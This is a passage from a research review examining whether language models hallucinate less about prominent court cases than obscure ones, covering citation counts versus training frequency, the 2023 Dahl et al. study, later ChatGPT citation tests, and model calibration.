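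Choosing extremes also lowers the correlation within each group, because the group's members differ less from one another than the full 5,000 do. If page views and training frequency (both on a logarithmic scale) had a bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of 0.5, a sample like this one would have a correlation of about 0.73 overall and only about 0.2 within each group. So a moderate correlation across all entities could produce figures not far from the published ones.

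Still, the sampling probably doesn't explain all of the weak correlation between page views and training frequency among rare entities. The larger model's judgments covered the same narrow group, yet their correlation with training frequency was 0.308, three times that of page views.

Two other comparisons were not limited to the extremes of a frequency list, but their results disagree. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.351 between page views and frequency for 35,868 entities. However, it counted frequency in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles, about 100 million tokens, where the sports network ESPN appeared only once. Counts that small depend partly on chance, which lowers the correlation.

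*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.814 between the popularity scores of 525 concepts and their counts in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. One of the three least popular concepts was "Dark Souls (video game)", with 49 occurrences. That is oddly few for a bestselling game, probably because the search was for the whole title, including the brackets, and few people write it that way.

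When a model's training text is secret, researchers can use the probability the model assigns to a name to estimate its familiarity. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with 22 open models. They averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each entity's name, given no context, and compared the result with page views. The rank correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. The paper reports a mean of 0.70, although the 22 values it lists average 0.67.

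These numbers are a weaker check than a count, because they depend on how well a model has learned as well as on its training text. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the correlation rose from 0.51 for the smallest to 0.85 for the largest. Models of one family usually share most of their training text, so the difference probably comes from their size. The wording of a case's name also affects the numbers. "United States v. 24 Cases" starts with some of the most common words in American law, so a model could give that name a fairly high probability even if the case never appeared in its training text.

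### Every citation is a mention

Citations are closer to training frequency than page views are in one respect, because they count written mentions of a case rather than readers. When the tomato paste opinion cites the herring roe case, any collection that includes the opinion also includes a mention of the herring roe case.

Unlike a link in a database of facts such as Wikidata, a citation in an opinion adds to the training text itself. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) considered such databases only a partial view of what a model reads, so they counted names directly in Dolma, the training text of earlier OLMo models.

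The number of times a model sees case i during training is roughly:

mentions of i = Σ (copies of opinion j × times j mentions i) + mentions outside court opinions

The sum runs over all opinions j in the training text, including the case's own. "Copies" means how many times the opinion appears during training, either because several websites reproduce it or because the developer repeats the source. If every opinion appeared once, each citing opinion mentioned the case once, and nobody else wrote about it, the number of mentions would be the citation count plus the mentions in the case's own opinion.

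PageRank differs from this in two ways. It gives more weight to citations from important opinions, and it splits the score an opinion passes on equally among the cases it cites. Training doesn't split anything this way, because an opinion that cites fifty cases contains all fifty names, and training on it adjusts the model a little toward each.

PageRank and citation counts can rank cases very differently. Suppose 200 trial court opinions cite a case, and each opinion has the minimum PageRank score and cites fifty cases. With a damping factor of 0.85, the case receives 200 × 0.85 / 50 = 3.4 times the minimum score from these citations. Suppose only five opinions cite another case, but each has twenty times the minimum score and cites ten cases. That case receives 5 × 0.85 × 20 / 10 = 8.5 times the minimum, so it ranks well above the first case, which has forty times as many citations.

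Where court opinions make up most of the legal text in training, a raw citation count should track training frequency better than PageRank does. The argument is weaker for famous cases, which textbooks, newspapers and encyclopedias cover at length, because PageRank might predict that coverage better. Important opinions are also likely to exist in more copies, which would justify giving extra weight to the citations they contain.

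Whether prominence shows how often a fact appeared in training depends largely on whether the training text contains court opinions in bulk. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) judged that models had almost certainly seen federal opinions, so it changed the parties' names before testing the models. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) similarly replaced case names and citations to find out whether good results came from memory.

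Some public collections contain court opinions. *Pile of Law* (2022), for example, has about 4.5 million from CourtListener. But *SwaFlow* (2026) lists no separate source of court opinions in its breakdown of OLMo 3's main training text, which is about 76% general web text by weight. The web text may include many opinions from legal websites, but nobody selected it to cover every case, so a district court opinion could be missing, along with all the citations in it.

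For trivia, the choice of collection hardly matters. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five collections and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A count from a public collection is therefore a reasonable guide to a secret one for questions such as where Dante was born. Obscure court cases may be different, because a developer's decision to include or leave out a case law archive can determine whether they appear several times or not at all.

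### Naming a case and saying who wrote it

A full citation to the herring roe case, 87 F. Supp. 826 (D. Me. 1949), includes the court (the District of Maine) and the year, but not Judge Clifford's name. American lawyers usually add a judge's name to a citation only when they rely on a concurrence or dissent, so even thousands of citations to a majority opinion may rarely mention its author.

A case can appear often in training while a particular fact about it appears rarely. Every full citation repeats the year, but for an obscure case, the name of the opinion's author may appear only at the top of the opinion. The year of a district court case with fifty citations could then appear in training far more often than the year of a case with none, even if their authors' names appear equally often. If so, a citation index should predict accuracy on years better than accuracy on authors, at least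 among cases that nobody outside the courts writes about.

Experiments on other kinds of facts suggest that this distinction matters. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned only the name in the question, or only the name in the answer. Overall, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. They argue that a single name's count predicts accuracy only because common names tend to appear together more often.

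In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with small models they trained on English Wikipedia. They labeled every passage with the entities it mentioned, including indirect mentions such as "the team", so they could count how many training passages mentioned each entity. For their billion-parameter model, accuracy on PopQA tracked the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked page views or the separate counts for the subject and the answer.

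A document can mention both a case and a judge without saying that the judge wrote the opinion. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, they found that a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. A legal history that mentions both Warren and Brown will probably say that Warren wrote the opinion, but one that mentions Clifford and the herring roe case might mention him only as the judge in a different food case.

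The order of the names can also matter. He et al. found that OLMo 2 was better at recognizing a fact when the frequent name came before the rare one. In one example, the model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona had a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul had a sibling named Diego. "Did Judge Clifford decide this case?" and "Was this case decided by Judge Clifford?" may therefore differ in difficulty, although they ask for the same fact.

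Scientific papers are the closest parallel to court cases. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend 100 papers across twenty computer science topics. Among the 81 that existed, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the bibliographic details GPT-4.1 gave matched the real ones. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and this similarity was 0.75. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the details matched nearly word for word.

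Niimi assumes that citation counts stand for training frequency and does not check this against any training text. The assumption is plausible for papers because each citation in a reference list repeats the authors, title, year and journal, which are all the facts the model had to give. A legal citation likewise repeats a case's year and its place in the reporter, but it does not name the judge who wrote the opinion. Niimi's result therefore supports using citation counts more for questions about year or reporter location than for questions about authorship.

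### Checking the legal index

No published study appears to have compared court cases' citation counts or PageRank scores with how often the cases appear in a model's training text. Dahl and colleagues used PageRank percentiles to measure a case's prominence, and that use doesn't depend on how often the case appeared in training. But anyone who explains their results by what the models had read assumes that prominence and training frequency are related.

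Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) released a suitable collection, *The Common Pile v0.1*, which contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. It includes 40 million pages of court decisions from the Caselaw Access Project and opinions from CourtListener. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on a filtered version of the collection. A researcher could count mentions of a case in that version and then ask the Comma models about the case.

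The sample should cover the whole range of citation counts, with plenty of cases from the middle. A sample of only famous and obscure cases would repeat the problem with the 0.755 figure. Supreme Court, appeals court and district court cases also need separate results, because differences between the courts could produce all of a pooled correlation.

Mentions of a court case are in one respect easier to find than mentions of a person or place, because a reporter citation such as 347 U.S. 483 almost always refers to a single case. A name can be more ambiguous. "Buffalo", for example, can be a city, a football team or an animal. Gottesman and colleagues found that when a search used all of an entity's known names, in the worst case only 27% of the passages it returned were about the right entity.

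But opinions also refer to cases in other ways. *MExAS* (2026), a test of search systems, hid the identity of cited cases in about 61,000 passages from federal decisions. This required masking short forms, parallel citations (the same case in a different reporter), "Id." and the case's name, and 806 passages still had to be dropped because some trace of the case remained. It is uncertain whether a mention like "Id." teaches a model anything about a case. Gottesman and colleagues found that, for very frequent facts, correct answers were associated with a higher share of passages that spelled out both names. It would make sense to count full citations and other references separately.

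The researcher would then count passages that mention both the case and the answer, such as a citation with the judge's name nearby, and read a sample to see how many state who wrote the opinion. Separate counts for the year, the court and the author would show whether one prominence index works for all three.

The same opinion can appear in both the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener, and the Common Pile's filter may not remove the second copy. The filter treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of twenty words. One misread word changes every run that includes it. If scanning errors affect one word in a hundred, only about 82% of the runs still match (0.99 to the power of 20), and the filter keeps both copies. It starts to miss duplicates at about one error in 190 words. Badly scanned opinions, many of them probably old, are therefore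 more likely to stay in twice, unless a separate filter for scanning errors removes them.

Training also repeats some sources more than others. The plan for the first Comma model allowed up to six passes over a source, and training for the second model made as many as 16 passes over some sources. A count therefore has to be multiplied by the number of passes to show how often a case appeared in training.

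Citation counts are bound to agree with the number of opinions that mention a case, apart from filtering and scanning errors, because the Caselaw Access Project computed its citation network from the same opinions that are in the Common Pile. It would be more informative to compare citation counts with mentions on web pages and in books, repeated copies, and statements of the particular fact. The Comma models' answers would provide a further test. If a plain citation count predicted their accuracy about as well as the direct counts did, researchers would have a better reason to use it for models whose training text they cannot see.

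## Do models know prominent cases better than obscure ones?

Language models in 2023 made fewer mistakes about prominent court cases than about obscure ones, but many about both. The main evidence comes from Dahl and colleagues, who put more than 800,000 questions about federal cases to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2.

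The sample contains 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts. To spread it over time and place, the researchers sampled Supreme Court cases by year, appeals cases by circuit and year, and district court cases by state and year. This gives small states and years with few cases much more weight than a simple random sample would. The Supreme Court cases start in 1794, the appeals cases in 1895 and the district court cases in 1932.

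### How the study checked the answers

The study had fourteen tasks, from naming the court to stating the holding. For nine of them, Dahl and colleagues could look up the right answer in databases such as the Caselaw Access Project and Shepard's Citations. They switched off the randomness in the model's choice of words and asked each question twice, once by itself and once after three worked examples. They graded fairly leniently. A judge's name only had to match roughly, and any passage from the majority opinion counted as a correct quotation. They did not count declining to answer as a hallucination.

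The other five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding, have no ready-made answers in a database, so the researchers asked each question twice with randomness switched on and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers can't both be right, so a contradiction proves at least one hallucination. On a sample of 100, GPT-4's judgments matched those of two researchers about as well as the two researchers' judgments matched each other.

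The contradiction test misses any mistake that a model makes twice, so it gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compared 300 of the stated holdings with the opinions on Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Only 42 were right, but the contradiction test had passed 115, so at least 73 of those it passed were wrong.

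### Results by task and court

GPT-4 had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the four models. These are its rates in percent. The prompts for the first nine tasks included worked examples. The last five rows are lower bounds, measured on 100 cases per court without examples in the prompts.

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 18.1 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
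| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| What is its citation? | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45.2 | 49.8 | not asked |
| Quote the opinion | 85.4 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| Name a case it cites | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| When was it overruled? | 72.5 | not asked | not asked |
| Do these two cases agree? | 44.9 | not asked | not asked |
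| What were the facts? | 46 | 75 | 71 |
| How did the case reach this court? | 47 | 66 | 73 |
| What happened to it afterwards? | 8 | 45 | 48 |
| What was the core legal question? | 57 | 81 | 76 |
| What was the central holding? | 60 | 83 | 77 |

Across the first nine tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%, with PaLM 2 between the last two. Dahl and colleagues pooled the results for all the models on these tasks and found the fewest hallucinations about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases.

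Part of that difference arises because some answers are easier to guess. The citation in each question gives away the level of the court, so a random guess among the 1, 13 or 94 courts at that level would be wrong 0%, 92% or 99% of the time. Other tasks are weak tests of knowledge at any level. Affirm-or-reverse has two possible answers, and GPT-4 did hardly better than a coin toss. Asking whether a case exists mostly tests a model's tendency to say yes or no. After the worked examples, Llama 2 denied that any of the real cases existed.

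A low hallucination rate also need not mean that a model knows the answer. GPT-4's rate for citations falls from 69% for the Supreme Court to 27% for the district courts because it declined to answer much more often about district court cases. Subtracting the refusals that Dahl and colleagues report gives the share of questions GPT-4 got right:

| Task | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
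|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 100% | 50.9% | 16.9% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 19.8% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Name a case it cites | 16.7% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| What is its citation? | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Quote the opinion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Supreme Court cases have a clearer advantage here. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on citations, but its accuracy also fell, from 35.7% for the Supreme Court to 7.4% for the courts of appeals and 0.4% for the district courts.

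Even for the Supreme Court, these scores are low. GPT-4 named the right author 20% of the time, while picking at random from the nine justices sitting that year would be right about 11% of the time.

The courts of appeals are more prominent than the district courts, yet all four models named the right author slightly more often for district court cases. This may be because the sample includes many cases from small states, which have few federal trial judges at any one time. A model that can identify where such a case comes from has a fair chance of guessing the judge. The author of an appeals opinion may also be harder to identify because the opinion lists at least three judges, only one of whom wrote it.

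A question with a false premise gave further evidence that models handle Supreme Court cases better. Dahl and colleagues asked what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote. GPT-4 accepted the premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and GPT-3.5 in 34% and 41%. PaLM 2 almost always accepted it, and Llama 2 almost never did, often because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

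GPT-4 also contradicted itself least about Supreme Court cases on all five of the harder tasks. But the gap on later history (8% against 45% and 48%) is misleading. GPT-4 tended to say that the litigation ended with the Supreme Court's decision, which is often false because the Court sends many cases back to a lower court. It made this mistake consistently, so the contradiction test missed it. The differences between appeals and district courts on these tasks are too small to mean much with 100 cases each.

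### Prominence within the Supreme Court

Levels of courts differ in more than prominence, for example in the number of judges to choose from. Dahl and colleagues therefore also compared Supreme Court cases with one another, using the PageRank percentiles from the Caselaw Access Project. The higher a case's percentile, the less the models hallucinated about it. The hallucination rate began to fall much more steeply around the 90th percentile for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, but not for Llama 2.

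Dahl and colleagues suggest that the three models may favor the best-known decisions especially strongly. But plotting by percentile can produce a bend like this even if nothing special happens at the 90th percentile. Suppose mentions of cases follow Zipf's law, and the hallucination rate falls by 10 points with each tenfold increase in mentions. A case at the 90th percentile has ten times as many mentions as the least mentioned case, so the rate falls by 10 points over the first 90 percentiles. A case at the 99th percentile has ten times as many again, so the rate falls by another 10 points over just nine percentiles. On a chart, the line would be nearly flat and then drop sharply, although each tenfold increase had the same effect. Plotting the results against the logarithm of citation count would help show whether the most famous cases are different. The percentiles also probably rank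 each case against all 6.7 million in the database, so the bend may not mark the top tenth of the Court's own cases.

The pooled rate probably understates how much prominence matters for facts that models partly know, because it includes a task GPT-4 always got right (naming the court that decided the case) and one it almost never got right (providing a quotation). Eight of the Supreme Court tasks had about 5,000 questions each, so if the hallucination rate fell by 40 points on authors and citations and stayed the same on the other six, the pooled rate would fall by only 10 points.

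Llama 2 may have stored too few facts for a bend to show. Page views also predicted the accuracy of small models only weakly on PopQA.

Guessing could account for some of the prominence effect on questions about who wrote an opinion. When models named the wrong justice, they tended to repeat certain names. Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name his colleague John McLean. If famous justices wrote a larger share of the prominent opinions, guessing a famous justice would be right more often on prominent cases, even if the model knew nothing about them.

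### Old cases, new cases and the D.C. Circuit

The age of a case mattered too. Taken together, the four models hallucinated most about the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and least about those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice.

PageRank favors old cases, so it would not predict this pattern. The models' training text probably contains far more recent writing than old writing, so how often people have mentioned a case recently might predict the models' errors better than the case's all-time PageRank score.

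The Supreme Court sample ends in 2015, years before the four models came out, so even its newest decisions were available for training. But other courts and writers had had less time to discuss those decisions. Stanford HAI warns that models' best performance may therefore lag several years behind current law.

The worked examples don't explain the pattern, because Dahl and colleagues also found it, in a weaker form, without them. The examples could still have favored the Warren years, since one of them named Earl Warren as Brown's author.

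Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on cases from the Ninth Circuit (California and nearby states), the Second (New York and nearby states), the Third (Pennsylvania and nearby states) and the First (Maine and nearby states). They did poorly on circuits in the middle of the country. To compare the circuits fairly, Dahl and colleagues used only cases decided after 1981, because the newest circuit was created in 1982.

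Most of these results fit the idea that models know influential courts better. The Second Circuit is important in financial law and the Third in corporate law, while the Ninth hears more cases than any other circuit. Stanford HAI suggests that courts and writers cite and discuss some cases more often, so the training data contains more about them. But the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court. Dahl and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

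Guessing might explain part of the gap between the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit. Dahl and colleagues found that models name the best-known courts too often. A model that answered "Ninth Circuit" whenever it was unsure would get every unfamiliar Ninth Circuit case right and every unfamiliar D.C. Circuit case wrong. Identifying the court is one of the seven tasks pooled in the results for appeals courts, so this habit could create a gap of up to 14 points between two circuits. Results for the other six tasks would show whether the models really know less about D.C. Circuit cases.

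A court's influence also differs from the prominence of its average case. A court can issue a few famous decisions and many that hardly anyone cites. The sample contained both kinds, and the study did not compare the circuits' cases by PageRank.

Guessing may affect the results for district courts too. The models did well on cases from New York, as prominence would predict, but also on cases from Hawaii and Idaho. New York has four federal district courts, but Hawaii and Idaho have only one each, so a model that recognizes either state can name the court without knowing the case.

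### What newer models have changed

All four models are long out of date, and no published study appears to have repeated the PageRank analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. Reviews still rely on the old result. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), for example, repeats the finding that models hallucinate less about more prominent cases.

The closest thing to an update is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who tested eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free users at some point. The researchers collected court filings that contained invented citations, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave every model the same 92 drafting tasks. One task was to write an objection for a woman after a judge refused to let her sue without paying court fees. The models produced more than 8,000 citations,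 which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.

A citation counted as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the volume and page cited. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The count excluded real cases that a model cited for points they don't support, so the true error rates are higher than the reported ones.

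The rate of hallucinated citations fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The models averaged about eleven citations per document. If errors were independent, a document with eleven citations would have a 13% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate and a 53% chance at the 6.57% rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which increases the risk.

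These percentages cannot be compared with the 58% for GPT-4 in 2023, because Dahl and colleagues chose the cases for that test, including many that a model would never bring up by itself. In the later experiment, the models chose which cases to cite, and a model can avoid many errors by sticking to famous ones.

The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited famous cases. Half of the cases they cited had more than 500 citations from later opinions. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105, yet they hallucinated far less. This suggests that they knew moderately prominent cases better than the GPT-3.5 models did. The comparison doesn't show how well they knew cases with five citations or none, and Liu and colleagues did not report hallucination rates by prominence. A move to obscure cases doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all.

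Evidence from Japan also shows that a newer model can have a higher error rate. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked the laws and precedents that models mentioned in their exam answers. Without worked examples, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 34.7% of its mentions, compared with 11.7% for the older GPT-4o. But o3 made 681 mentions and GPT-4o only 103, so o3 also produced almost five times as many correct ones. A model that mentions more laws and precedents may have to include more obscure ones, which could raise its error rate even if it knows more. The study did not measure how prominent the laws and precedents were, so it cannot test this explanation.

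LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) argues more hopefully that hallucination falls fairly consistently with each generation of models. It relies on the 2023 figures of 88% for Llama 2, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 58% for GPT-4. These cover models of different sizes from two companies, all tested for the same study, so they are weak evidence of a trend over time. The ChatGPT experiment is better evidence because it tested successive models from one company on the same tasks. It found a large improvement followed by a partial reversal.

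That experiment covers only one company's default models, none of them released in 2026. The researchers' summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. People who pay for stronger models may get better results.

Court records don't reliably measure model accuracy either. By October 2026, a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations had 2,203 entries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). That number depends on how many people use AI to write filings and how often judges notice the errors, so it can rise even while models improve.

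Matthew Dahl has since tested much newer models for *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), but that benchmark tests whether models can format citations according to the Bluebook, the standard American citation guide. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 51.3% fully right. A model can fail this test by abbreviating a case reporter's name incorrectly, even if it knows the case well.

Repeating the 2023 study would be fairly easy, because Dahl and colleagues published their questions and answers. But newer models may have been trained on those answers, which would inflate their scores on obscure cases. A fair test would draw new cases in the same way and count right answers and refusals separately for each prominence band. It could then show whether newer models still do worse on cases that judges rarely cite than on famous ones.

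## Does confidence fall when the case is obscure?

The models that Dahl and colleagues tested in 2023 were mostly less confident about cases from lower courts, but their confidence stayed far above their accuracy. The study reports calibration errors, not average confidence, so the confidence levels have to be calculated.

### Ten samples per question

OpenAI and Google did not let users see the token probabilities of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so Dahl and colleagues measured confidence as the share of ten samples that matched a model's original answer. They generated the original answer at temperature 0, where the model picks the most probable token at every step, and the samples at temperature 1, where it picks each token at random, in proportion to the token's probability.

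Ten samples give only a rough estimate of confidence on a single question. If the true chance of a match is 50%, the estimate falls between 30% and 70% about nine times in ten. Over 5,000 questions the errors largely cancel, so mean confidence is quite precise.

Random errors in the confidence estimates do not cancel in the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model has a true confidence of 50% in every answer and is right half the time, which is perfect calibration. By luck, some answers will get an estimate of 30% and others 70%, though both groups are right half the time. The measured ECE would be about 0.12 instead of 0. The study corrects for having few questions per group, but this error comes from having few samples per question, so the correction doesn't remove it.

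The study gives expected calibration errors (ECEs) for seven of the nine tasks with answers in a database. It leaves out the other two, quoting an opinion and naming a case that the opinion cites, probably because these have many right answers. A model that gave ten different genuine quotations would look unsure of all of them.

### Calibration overall

Before the models' confidence was rescaled, the ECE across all tasks and courts was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 hallucinated least of the four but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

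Llama 2's figure is much higher because of its answers to one question, whether a case exists. After seeing worked examples, it answered that none of the real cases existed, and nearly all of its samples gave the same answer, so its accuracy was zero and its confidence was above 99%. Averaged over the tasks with about 5,000 questions per court, its ECE is 0.44 with this question and 0.30 without it.

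Some of Dahl and colleagues' results contradict their statement that the errors ran toward overconfidence in all cases. When asked without worked examples whether a district court case existed, PaLM 2 was correct 98.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.183. Overconfidence of that size would require an impossible mean confidence of 117%, so the model must have been underconfident, with a mean of about 80% if all the error ran that way. GPT-3.5 was also underconfident on this question when given worked examples. Overconfidence is still a fair description of the results on the other tasks.

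### Was calibration worse for lower courts?

Dahl and colleagues also write that calibration is poorer on tasks about lower courts. Stanford HAI, in its summary of an earlier version without GPT-4, calls overconfidence "particularly evident" there. The detailed results support this for the question of which court decided a case, but mostly not for the question of who wrote the opinion. These are the ECEs after worked examples:

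| Model | Which court? Supreme Court | Which court? Appeals | Which court? District | Author? Supreme Court | Author? Appeals | Author? District |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.145 | 0.454 | 0.357 | 0.320 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.001 | 0.355 | 0.099 | 0.347 | 0.142 | 0.096 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.000 | 0.161 | 0.094 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| Llama 2 | 0.009 | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.481 |

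Even on the court question, calibration did not worsen steadily from the highest court to the lowest. All four models were worst calibrated on appeals cases. Their near-perfect scores on Supreme Court cases mean little, because the citation in the question reveals the answer.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 have the same ECE and the same hallucination rate, 87.0%, when naming district courts with worked examples. Their results also match without worked examples, with an ECE of 0.163 and a hallucination rate of 81.5%. Two such different models are unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

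On authorship, three of the four models were better calibrated for district courts than for the Supreme Court. The questions about whether a case exists and what its citation is also covered all three levels of courts. Across all models, with and without worked examples, ECE was higher for district courts than for the Supreme Court in all eight comparisons on the court question, but in only four of the 24 on authorship, existence and citation.

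### How confident were the models?

The ECE measures only the distance between confidence and accuracy, so a lower ECE for obscure courts doesn't show whether confidence fell. But if a model was overconfident in every group of answers, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The next table uses this sum to estimate mean confidence on the authorship question. The accuracies exclude refusals, and Dahl and colleagues did not report the confidence estimates.

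| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% right, 65% confident | 4% right, 39% confident | 8% right, 40% confident |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% right, 50% confident | 2% right, 16% confident | 5% right, 14% confident |
| PaLM 2 | 14% right, 28% confident | 1% right, 13% confident | 2% right, 6% confident |
| Llama 2 | 12% right, 57% confident | 1% right, 66% confident | 1% right, 49% confident |

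GPT-4's confidence fell by 26 points from Supreme Court cases to courts of appeals cases, while its accuracy fell by 16. This narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) improved. Accuracy started at 20%, so it had little room to fall.

GPT-4 was more overconfident, relative to its accuracy, about the courts of appeals than about the Supreme Court. Its confidence was about three times its accuracy for the Supreme Court and about eleven times for the courts of appeals. A lawyer who relied on that confidence would expect 39 correct names in 100 appeals cases and get about four.

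The calculation gives the highest mean confidence that fits the results. If GPT-4 was underconfident in some groups of answers, those groups also added to the ECE, and its true mean confidence was lower. The correction can't be large when accuracy is tiny, because confidence can't fall below accuracy by more than the accuracy itself. The lowest possible mean confidence is the ECE minus the accuracy. For appeals judges, GPT-4's mean confidence was therefore between about 32% and 39%, so it was certainly overconfident. For Supreme Court authors, the range is much wider, from 26% to 65%. The size of the fall in confidence thus depends on assuming that GPT-4 was overconfident throughout, which fits the researchers' description of their results.

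GPT-4's confidence also seems to have fallen on the question of which court decided a case, from 100% for the Supreme Court to 85% for the courts of appeals and 31% for district courts. Its accuracy was 100%, 51% and 17%, respectively.

The same calculation doesn't work for every task. GPT-4 declined to give a citation for 73% of district court cases. The study's formula for the ECE counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but its description of the calibration chart counts it as a non-hallucination. GPT-4's mean confidence on these citations was about 10% or about 83%, depending on which is right. On the authorship task, it declined at most 0.3% of the time, so the choice makes almost no difference.

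Confidence may fall between courts for reasons other than prominence. The Supreme Court has nine justices at any one time, while the lower courts have hundreds of judges. A model that is only guessing will repeat the same name more often when it has fewer names to choose from, which raises its confidence as measured by sampling.

### A low ECE for answers that are nearly all wrong

PaLM 2 had an ECE of 0.001 when it gave citations for district court cases after seeing worked examples, because its confidence matched its accuracy. It got about one in a thousand right, and its confidence was also close to zero because its ten samples almost never repeated its original answer.

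When a model is always wrong, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its mean confidence. Such a model gets a nearly perfect score if it invents a different citation each time, and a very poor one if it keeps repeating the same invention. GPT-3.5's ECE of 0.029 on Supreme Court citations looks much worse than PaLM 2's 0.001, but GPT-3.5 got 36% of the citations right.

PaLM 2's low confidence would be a useful warning if users saw it. But someone who asks a chatbot for a citation normally gets a single answer, with a volume and page number like any real citation, and doesn't ask ten more times to see whether it changes. The low ECE also doesn't help users find the rare correct citation.

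Low scores of this kind are most likely on obscure cases, where accuracy is close to zero. A comparison of famous and obscure cases therefore needs to report accuracy and mean confidence alongside the ECE.

### Confidence by PageRank

Dahl and colleagues report hallucination rates by PageRank percentile and ECEs by court, but not ECEs by percentile, so their results can't show whether confidence is lower for an obscure Supreme Court case than for a famous one. That comparison would be more informative than one between courts, because the number of justices to choose from is nearly the same for both cases.

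Anyone could make this comparison without querying a model again. The researchers published their raw model responses, which should include the ten samples, and the Caselaw Access Project publishes the percentiles. The 5,000 Supreme Court cases would make ten prominence bands of 500. With accuracy around 20%, the margin of error for each band would be about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large change in the overconfidence gap.

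Who wrote the opinion would be a good question to start with, because GPT-4 almost always answered it and got some answers right and others wrong. No published study appears to have done this analysis, or to have measured how newer models' confidence varies with the prominence of court cases.

### Confidence about a little-known law

The closest recent legal evidence concerns legislation. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compared answers about the GDPR, the European Union's well-known data protection law, with answers about Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The test had 60 questions about each law, each in English and Arabic. Some asked which article covered a subject, such as transferring data abroad. Others asked for an article that did not exist. The instructions always allowed the model to say that there was no such article or that it was unsure.

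Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B correctly identified which article covered a subject 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference, so the models apparently lacked knowledge of the law rather than the language.

The models also stated their confidence, which averaged 95% for correct answers and 91% for fabricated citations. Alrajeh does not give separate averages for the two laws, but 82 of the 90 fabrications concerned the Saudi law. Even if the other eight had all come with 100% confidence, the Saudi fabrications would have averaged about 90%. A compliance officer who ignored every answer below 80% confidence would still have received 91% of the fabrications.

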